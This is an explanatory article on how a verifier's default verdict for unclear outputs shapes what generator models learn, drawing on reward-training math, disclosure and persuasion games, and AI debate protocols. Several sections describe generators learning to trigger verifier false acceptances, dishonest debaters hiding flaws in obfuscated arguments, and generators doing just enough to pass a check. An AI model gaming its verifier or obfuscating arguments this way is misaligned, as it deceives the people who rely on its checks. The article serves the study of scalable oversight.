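# How a verifier's default verdict under ambiguity shapes what generators learn to produce

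## What is a verifier's default verdict?

A verifier's default verdict is the one it returns, accept or reject, when the available information does not settle whether an output is good. Verifiers are automatic checkers that developers use to train, correct and test AI language models. The model whose outputs are checked is called the generator. Some verifiers are rules that compare a final answer with an answer key. Others are test suites that run a program and look for failures, reward models (neural networks trained to score outputs), or AI judges (language models that grade another model's work).

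A verifier errs when it accepts a bad output (a false acceptance, or false positive) or rejects a good one (a false rejection, or false negative). The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. If the unclear outputs include both good and bad ones, a permissive default (accept when unsure) falsely accepts the bad ones, and a sceptical default (reject when unsure) falsely rejects the good ones.

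*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when evidence is insufficient or contradictory, a court still decides the case, and the burden of proof determines which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. A verifier that must accept or reject also has a rule for ambiguous cases, although often nobody has written it down.

A verifier's default matters because generators learn from its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the verdict is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a common method called GRPO. The generator samples a group of answers to one question, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely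 and answers below it less likely. Suppose a group of eight holds two clearly right answers, five clearly wrong ones and one unclear one. The unclear answer scores about −0.58 under a sceptical default, the same as the wrong answers, and about +1.29 under a permissive default, the same as the right ones, because the calculation treats a default verdict like any other. If all eight answers are unclear, they all receive the same reward, so none scores above the average and the generator learns nothing from the question under either default.

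Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A generator can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Errors from default verdicts can easily be systematic, because vagueness is a feature of the output, but this depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

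### Where the ambiguity comes from

A model's output is sometimes unclear because it hedges, offers two final answers, or never reaches a conclusion. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives a judge two descriptions, one of a world where a false fact holds and one of the true world, without labeling which is true. The judge then reports which world a model's answer fits, or labels the answer "ambiguous" if it is "unclear, vague, or could align with either phenomenon". Anyone who used the same judge for training would still have to assign "ambiguous" a score, and that score would be the default verdict.

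In other cases the output is clear but the criterion is not. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish terms with several separate meanings ("harmful" might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm) from terms with one meaning but no sharp boundary (no particular height makes a person "tall"). The criterion can also be unclear for technical questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. One question requires the solver to assume a maximum number of cycles when applying Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The reference answer assumes ten million, so a model that assumes one million, an equally standard choice, gets no credit even if its reasoning is sound.

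Ambiguity can also arise because the verifier has too little evidence to decide, even when the output and the criterion are both clear. *OSReward* (2026) is a benchmark for AI judges that grade software agents operating a computer. Suppose such a judge has only screenshots, and the last one does not confirm that the task succeeded. The agent may have saved the file without the screenshot showing it. A verifier with access to the disk could tell whether the file was saved.

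These differences affect what a generator can learn from a default verdict. If the verifier rejects a muddled answer, it penalises something the generator can fix. If it rejects an answer because the question allows two conventions, it penalises the generator for guessing the wrong one. If it rejects a finished task because the screen does not show the result, it penalises the generator for what the verifier cannot see, although an agent might learn to leave evidence where the verifier can see it.

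### Where the default sits

The easiest defaults to find are those written into a verifier's instructions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompt for the AI judge that marks the test. The judge extracts the final answer from a response, or records "None" if there is no exact final answer, and then states whether the answer matches the reference. Its default is sceptical, since it must answer "no" if there is any "inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". The prompt also tells the judge to record 100% confidence if a response gives no confidence level. A wrong answer with no stated confidence therefore counts as a fully confident error in the exam's measure of calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right.

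The strictness is reasonable for a test with short, closed-ended answers, since credit for near misses would inflate scores. But the instruction covers only doubt about whether a response matches the key, not doubt about the key itself. The model that assumed one million cycles gave a clear answer, so the judge can reject it without any doubt about the match. Such cases may not be rare, since Phan and colleagues put the expert disagreement rate for their questions at 15.4%. A written default also leaves the judge some discretion. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which documents the use of OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, warns that other judge models and prompts could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision.

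Where the instructions do not cover doubtful cases, the judge model's own tendency to pass or fail them becomes the default. A working set-up can specify very little, as in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation software. According to its *Model Grading* documentation, the standard grader receives the question, the submission and a criterion, reasons step by step, and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect. The grader can give partial credit only if the user turns that option on.

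Judges disagree on such binary calls even when they have the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges by combining different models, prompts and levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received a question, a model's answer and the verified correct answer. All 60 judges agreed on 429 of the 600 items, and fewer than 90% agreed on 47 of the items. Judges often lean towards accepting (in *OSReward*, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one), but the lean varies from judge to judge.

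Other defaults are set by the code that handles unreadable replies, which people may not think of as passing judgment. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that in Inspect, the treatment depends on whose reply failed. If the model under test ignores the required answer format, its answer counts as incorrect. If the grader's verdict is unreadable, the sample goes unscored and is excluded from the average, which amounts to an abstention by the verifier. The documentation gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one that crashed during scoring and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.25, and counting them as right 0.75.

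Training pipelines make similar choices. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) never counts a malformed judge output as a positive verdict, so a parsing failure cannot earn a reward. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, answers cut off at the length limit received a penalty by default, even when the reasoning up to that point was sound. Excluding them from the update made training markedly more stable and improved the results.

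*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the parser could not read, and the parser silently filled in a 3 on every dimension. A flat 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's noisy 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

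A check also has a default verdict on cases it doesn't cover, and that verdict depends on the kind of check. An answer checker that compares strings rejects any answer it can't match, so "0.5" can fail against a reference of "1/2". In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A test suite, by contrast, accepts any behaviour it doesn't test. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

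The default may even come from the data a verifier consults. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four AI judges to check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw the old and the new document and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the links from that record, and for a deleted link the line read "in force". On the 24 wrong answers with a deleted link, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone but only 1 with the record added. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9. Both judges had enough evidence in the documents to catch nearly all the errors, but the record's default overrode it. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back some false alarms.

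### What each default costs

Whoever sets a default on purpose can derive it from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, c_FA the cost of a false acceptance and c_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × c_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_FR, which rearranges to p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR).

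If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the verifier should accept only outputs that are more than 80% likely to be correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false rejection is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the verifier should accept some outputs that are probably wrong. This rule assumes that the verifier's probabilities are calibrated. If a judge assigns a 90% probability of being correct to outputs that are correct only 70% of the time, it will accept them even when the threshold is 80%.

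A default verdict is cruder because it treats all unclear cases alike. For example, a verifier might judge 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. Twenty are unclear, and 10 of those are correct. If the verifier judges every clear case correctly, all its errors come from the default.

| | Accept when unsure | Reject when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 70 | 50 |
| Bad answers accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 of 40 |
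| Good answers rejected | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Total cost, at 4 and 1 | 40 | 10 |

Both defaults make ten mistakes, so both verifiers are 90% accurate. They differ on Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate (a perfect verifier scores 1 and an uninformative one 0). Rejecting by default scores higher here, but only because correct answers outnumber bad ones, so its ten errors are divided by a larger total. With 40 correct answers and 60 bad ones, and the same 20 unclear cases, the two values of J would swap.

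Published figures for a judge's "leniency" need similar care, because papers define the word differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. By that definition, the permissive verifier in the table would score 100% and the sceptical one 0%, however few errors either made. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as the average amount by which a judge's total score exceeds the true total. False acceptances and false rejections then cancel out, so a judge that makes many of both can look neutral.

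The table also holds the 20 unclear answers fixed, which is fair for a single batch of work. But a generator in training may start to produce more or fewer unclear answers, and the share of them that are correct may also change.

### Learning from verdicts and revising on feedback

One way a generator responds to a verifier is through training, in which an algorithm uses the verdicts to adjust the generator's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The change is lasting and can carry over to questions the verifier never saw. A bare accept or reject gives no reason, so the generator cannot discount a verdict that was only a default.

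Revision within one session does not change the generator's weights. A critic, which is a model that writes out the faults it finds, adds its comments to the conversation, and the generator writes a new draft after reading them. A critic's precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, and its recall is the share of the real faults that it reports. A critic that mentions every suspicion will tend to gain recall and lose precision. Its false alarms come with a location and an explanation, which the generator can check and dispute, though it may also "repair" something that worked. The direct effect ends with the session unless developers later train a model on the revised drafts. Loops like the one that promoted the broken judge prompt fall between training and single-session revision, because the weights stay fixed but the winning prompt carries over into later runs.

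## What does theory say a generator will do when it knows the default?

Economists and computer scientists have studied decision makers who depend on evidence from someone with a stake in the decision. Economists call the party with the evidence the sender and the party who decides the receiver, so a generator is a sender and its verifier is a receiver with a default verdict. The theories assume that the sender knows how the receiver will respond and chooses the reply that serves it best.

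### Assuming the worst about silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist can mislead buyers by keeping quiet about a product's quality. In one example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may write the exact number on the box, write "at least" some number, or leave the box blank, but may not lie.

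Suppose a box can hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples, with every number equally common, and buyers start by giving blank boxes the benefit of the doubt, paying for the average of 50 apples. Any seller with more than 50 then does better by labelling the box. The blank boxes now hold 0 to 50 apples, and once buyers notice this, they pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then label theirs too, and the average falls to about 12. This continues until only empty boxes are left blank.

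Grossman's buyers reach the end point without going through the rounds. They reason that "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the label, and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year, and economists call it unravelling. This result is a strong argument for a sceptical default, because every seller with a good box discloses what is in it, so scepticism never leads buyers to undervalue one.

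The argument holds only for claims that the seller can prove. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient might need four years of medical training to judge what the doctor has contributed to the study of ulcers. If good doctors cannot prove their quality, a patient who assumes the worst will treat them like bad ones. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A carmaker that cannot prove a car is well built can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign.

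Proof also has to be cheap, or some sellers will conceal how many apples they have even when buyers reason perfectly. Suppose that labelling a box costs as much as ten apples. A seller then labels only if the apples in the box, minus ten, are worth more than the price of a blank box. If the numbers have the same even spread as before, the cut-off is 20 apples. Boxes with fewer stay blank and sell for the price of ten apples, so a seller with exactly 20 gains nothing by labelling.

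For a language model, the condition most likely to fail is that the receiver knows the sender has the information. If only half of the apple sellers have counted, a blank box may come from a seller who doesn't know the number. In the same example, buyers then pay for about 41 apples when a box is blank, and sellers who have counted fewer than 41 leave their boxes blank to pass as sellers who never counted. If 90% have counted, buyers pay for only about 24 apples when a box is blank. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) describes the same pattern among company managers, who can withhold sufficiently bad news when investors give silence some benefit of the doubt.

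Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version for senders who may hold many kinds of evidence. In the receiver's best equilibrium, a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favourably to every message. Rappoport connects this with the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. By this reasoning, a missing citation should count more heavily against a model with a search tool than against one without.

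Rappoport also notes that unravelling can fail if the direction of the sender's bias varies. An apple seller always wants buyers to think the box is full, but a witness might favour either side in a dispute, so a court that hears nothing from the witness cannot tell which side to hold the silence against.

A lenient reading of silence can also change what the sender produces. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) describe an agent choosing between a project worth 4 for certain and a gamble worth 0 or 6 with equal chances, or 3 on average. The agent wants an observer to think highly of the result but only sometimes gets proof of it. If the observer expects the safe project, it values silence at 4. The agent can then gamble, show a 6 when it has proof, and otherwise stay silent, so that the observer's estimate averages more than 4. But the observer anticipates this,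 so if the agent gets proof at most half the time, the only equilibrium is for the agent to gamble and the observer to expect it. The observer's estimate then averages 3.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also add a challenger, who can disclose bad results. The agent becomes too cautious when the challenger has better access to proof, and chooses efficiently only when their access is equal. A critic that reports faults is such a challenger, so a generator facing a strong critic might learn to be cautious.

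Real receivers are often less sceptical than Grossman's buyers. In the laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing senders, while an unsophisticated or badly informed one cannot generally rely on competition to bring out the truth, though it helps more when the senders' interests are sharply opposed.

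### Giving the judge just enough

In disclosure games the sender usually starts with some evidence and decides what to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), the sender decides what evidence to gather. The main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which tests to run) but must report its full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed it.

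With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. By assumption, she then convicts. She ends up convicting 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

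The same calculation works for any threshold. Let p be the share of defendants who are guilty, t the probability of guilt that the judge requires, and C the share whom she convicts. At least a fraction t of the convicted must be guilty, or she would not convict them, so the guilty among them make up at least C × t of all defendants. Since only a share p are guilty,

C × t ≤ p, which gives C ≤ p / t.

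The prosecutor reaches this limit by incriminating all the guilty and as many of the innocent as the threshold allows. If p is at or above t, the judge convicts everyone without evidence, so the prosecutor has no reason to investigate.

| Probability of guilt required | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Convictions per 100 defendants | Share of convictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
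| 30% or less | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 10% |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

A stricter judge convicts fewer innocent people and lets no guilty ones go, because the prosecutor responds with better evidence. The table also shows why it can help to set a stricter threshold than the harm from each kind of error would suggest. With a 50% threshold, the judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone. With a 90% threshold, she is right about nearly 97. A human judge might struggle to keep to 90%, because when a defendant has a 60% probability of guilt, convicting is more likely to be right than acquitting, but a verifier with a fixed threshold does not have this difficulty.

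These gains depend on the prosecutor being able to run any investigation. If no available test could raise the probability of guilt above 85%, a judge who required 90% would acquit all 30 guilty defendants. A generator is in the same position as this prosecutor when it has a correct answer but no way to demonstrate it.

The example also assumes that the judge can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in secret and can prove only certain things. In one example, the sender can prove only that a favourable state has at least a 50% probability, but would gain much more if the receiver believed 80%. The sender cannot credibly promise to meet the higher standard, because by stopping at 50% it could send the same message more often. The receiver therefore takes the message to mean exactly 50%, and the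 sender gathers evidence only to that level. If the sender can also prove a probability of at least 90%, it gathers evidence to that level instead. The receiver does best when the sender can prove only certainties, in which case the sender learns everything and reveals it. A verifier's pass/fail check is the equivalent of a provable message, and Escudé's result suggests that a generator will do just enough to pass it.

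### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. Computer scientists judge such a system by two properties. It is complete if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, and sound if no prover can get the verifier to accept a false one, apart from a small probability of error in each case. Neither property is much use alone, because a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything.

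Completeness resembles a low false-rejection rate, and soundness resembles a low false-acceptance rate. But soundness is more demanding because it must hold against every strategy a prover might use, including searching for the rare bad output that the verifier accepts. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad answers in a test set can still be badly unsound if a generator can learn to produce the kind of bad answers it accepts.

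Debate is meant to provide both properties when a claim is too complex for the judge to check. One AI system breaks its case into smaller claims, and an opposing system picks one to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. In a dispute about a large code change, the human might only have to check which version of a library is in use.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people tested such rules on physics questions. The researchers found fixes for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few flaws that neither debater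 can locate.

Their simplified illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite but extremely hard to factor. The honest debater cites a test that identifies composite numbers and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which.

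Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, because factoring is obviously the harder problem. The physics arguments were more alike. Every step of the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will find it only 2% of the time.

A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody has found a flaw rewards dishonest debaters for length and complexity, but a judge who rejects them also throws out long honest arguments. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly worked out already had around 30 steps each, and a human judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Small doubts matter when every step has to hold. If the 30 steps are independent and the judge is 96% sure of each, the conclusion has a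 probability of only 29%.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed rules that no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a probability it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the last round, when a human judges it. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

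If an argument has ten steps and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which, the estimator can call the conclusion false and still give each step a 90% probability, because each has a one-in-ten chance of being the false one. If the prover picks a step and claims that 90% is too low, the prover gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the step is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the dishonest prover does not benefit from a flaw that neither side can locate.

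But a dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a ten-step argument in which every step is true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each step, so the honest prover has only small errors to point out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

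The ten-step chain has ρ = 10, since errors of 0.1 in the steps are enough to overturn the conclusion. The paper's less fragile example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ = 4, so an estimator who denies the claim outright must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some study, which gives the honest prover a larger error to expose. Rewards also grow from round to round, so catching the estimator late outweighs any earlier losses.

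Whoever runs the debate chooses ρ in advance, and completeness holds only for arguments at least that stable. Soundness does not need the condition, because an honest estimator can answer any obfuscated argument, stable or not, with suitable uncertainty. This is why the authors describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, including the true ones, because it cannot tell the true and false ones apart. In other words, it has a sceptical default. (The original theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.)

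The hope is that training will teach provers to avoid fragile arguments. A prover defending a code change, for example, would supply many tests, so its case would survive doubts about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but they leave open how often claims have such support in practice.

Beth Barnes, replying to the 2025 post, praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of the original problem. Anyone could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was always accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and Barnes does not think the protocol solves the original examples. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.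 Irving agreed with much of this. The 2026 paper suggests that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the less precise ones.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities and shared knowledge, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against. Charlie Steiner raised the problem that the prover could exploit a human judge's bias by choosing the subclaims. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work. Both problems threaten soundness, so a sceptical default does not protect against them.

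### From strategic players to trained generators

These theories describe players who work out each other's best moves. A generator in training doesn't need to reason about the verifier, because reward selects among the samples it produces. Reward gives the generator the same kind of motive that a sale or a conviction gives the sender. The verifier is committed as the receiver is, as long as its weights and instructions stay fixed.

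A generator knows the default only as far as its samples reveal it. An apple seller can work out that a label would be profitable without ever having written one, but a generator has to produce a checkable justification at least occasionally before it can be rewarded for doing so under a sceptical default.

The theory's reasoning about the receiver is less likely to apply to a fixed verifier than its reasoning about the sender. Buyers pay less for unlabelled boxes as sellers label the fuller ones. A fixed verifier with a permissive default keeps giving full credit to answers that leave information out, so the generator never gains by including it unless developers change the verifier. The limit of p / t on convictions also fails, for a similar reason. It assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. A fixed verifier's confidence may stop being calibrated once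 the generator learns to make wrong answers look right, and a 90% threshold then no longer keeps wrong answers to a tenth of those accepted.

The two economic theories also differ in what the sender must know. Unravelling requires the sender to have the information, but a language model often does not know whether its answer is right, so a verifier that treats every gap as concealment will also punish honest ignorance. The prosecutor only needs to know which investigations lead to convictions, not who is guilty, and reward can similarly teach a generator which outputs the verifier accepts.

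Training may not find the debate strategies that the theorems describe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by constructing one, but nobody could run their procedure because each step requires the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Larger models did little better, and in a sample debate the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support.

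Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium do not reliably produce the intended behaviour in training, and they consider the failure structural. Their experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the AI that supplied the final judgments was unreliable. The smallest prover also barely changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a prover would do once it had learned to respond to the rewards.

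## How do wrong acceptances and wrong rejections change what is learned?

A training algorithm treats every verdict as correct, so a false acceptance makes a bad output more likely and a false rejection makes a good one less likely. The effect depends on how often each error occurs and whether the errors follow a pattern the generator can learn.

### When errors are random

Let r* be the reward an output deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let ρ+ be the false-acceptance rate and ρ− the false-rejection rate. If errors depend only on whether the output is correct, a wrong output earns ρ+ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ−. Gupta and Joshi put both cases in one formula:

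average reward = ρ+ + J × r*, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

This J is Youden's J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a share a of the answers is correct, the group's average is ρ+ + J × a, and the subtraction leaves

(ρ+ + J × r*) − (ρ+ + J × a) = J × (r* − a).

The ρ+ cancels because it is part of every answer's average reward. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct. With a perfect verifier, subtracting the average reward across all answers leaves +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. With ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, J is 0.6, and these become +0.45 and −0.15 on average. The signal has the same direction but 60% of the strength. If J is zero, no signal is left, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

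Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training with such a verifier in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, wrong answers eventually disappear whenever J is positive, so random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the correct verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt. The results after training are averages over five runs.

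| False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning in every row. The collapse in the last row is steep for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit. The training software scores those answers as zero, which adds false rejections and lowers J further.

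The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. A second experiment gives better evidence that noisy runs can catch up. On grade-school mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a different training algorithm, accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% both with perfect verdicts and with J at 0.3. But many training set-ups penalise the generator for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that, with this penalty, accuracy levels off below 100%, and at a lower level when J is small.

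### Which default gives the larger J

Neither paper applies J to default verdicts, but the additional step is short. Let a be the share of all outputs that are correct, u the share that are unclear, and c the share of the unclear ones that are correct. Suppose a verifier switches from rejecting unclear outputs to accepting them. It now accepts the wrong ones, which raises ρ+ by u(1 − c)/(1 − a). It also stops rejecting the correct ones, which lowers ρ− by uc/a. J therefore changes by

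uc/a − u(1 − c)/(1 − a) = u(c − a) / (a(1 − a)).

The result is negative exactly when c is less than a. So J is larger with default rejection when unclear outputs are correct less often than outputs in general, and with default acceptance when they are correct more often. Verdicts on clear outputs cancel, so the rule holds however many mistakes the verifier makes on them.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 answers were correct, 20 were unclear, and 10 of the 20 unclear answers were correct. The formula gives 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.24 = −0.083, which matches the fall in J from 0.83 to 0.75. With 40 correct answers instead of 60, J rises by 0.083.

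The rule can favour accepting unclear answers even when most of them are wrong. If a generator is right 10% of the time overall and its unclear answers are right 15% of the time, accepting them raises J. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the relevant accuracy is the accuracy on that question. The default with the larger J can therefore differ between easy and hard questions and can change as the generator improves.

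### Why equal J is not equal harm

Two verifiers with the same J can reward very different sets of answers. If 10 of 100 answers are correct, a verifier with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1 (J = 0.6) accepts 9 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so only 25% of the answers it rewards are correct. Swapping the two rates leaves J unchanged, but the verifier then accepts 7 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so 44% of the answers it rewards are correct.

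This difference affects the speed of learning because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is one half. Rad and colleagues show that, after this division, correct and wrong answers differ in average score by J / √(q(1 − q)). When most answers are wrong, extra false acceptances bring q closer to one half and shrink this gap.

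| Answers correct | ρ+ | ρ− | Rewarded answers that are correct | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 44% | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 1.22 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 88% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 96% | 1.64 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 98% | 1.25 |

At equal J, then, false acceptances slow learning more when the generator's accuracy is below 50%, and false rejections slow it more when accuracy is above 50%.

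Rad and colleagues' Python experiment took place well below that point. With J at 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the model gained 3.2 points when all the verifier's errors were false rejections and 1.8 points when they were all false acceptances. At that starting accuracy, the formula gives the verifier with only false rejections a gap 2.3 times as large. That figure assumes large groups, but the experiment used groups of eight. If every question had the average accuracy, nearly three-quarters of that verifier's groups would contain no accepted answer and contribute nothing to training, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.25.

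The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that false acceptances are "especially dangerous". It linked the result to a different part of the theory, which predicts that wrong answers die out faster in the long run when there are no false rejections. That prediction favours the verifier with only false acceptances, so it cannot explain the table. The later conference version cites the standard deviation instead, which fits better. A difference of 1.4 points with one small model is little support for a general rule. Gupta and Joshi note that practitioners get conflicting advice, either to prioritise precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) or to maximise J. The formula implies that precision deserves more weight while the generator is weak.

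### Errors a generator can learn to trigger

Random errors affect all outputs equally, so the error rates stay the same however the generator changes. But a default verdict applies only to unclear outputs, and a generator can learn to produce more or fewer of those.

In the 100-answer example, a permissive default accepts 70 answers, of which 60 are correct. Suppose training removes the 30 clearly wrong answers and leaves the mix of the others unchanged. Accuracy rises to 86%, and learning stops because every answer earns a reward. The verifier accepts all the remaining wrong answers, so its false-acceptance rate is now 100% and J has fallen from 0.75 to 0, although the verifier is unchanged. Under the sceptical default, training can continue until only clearly correct answers remain.

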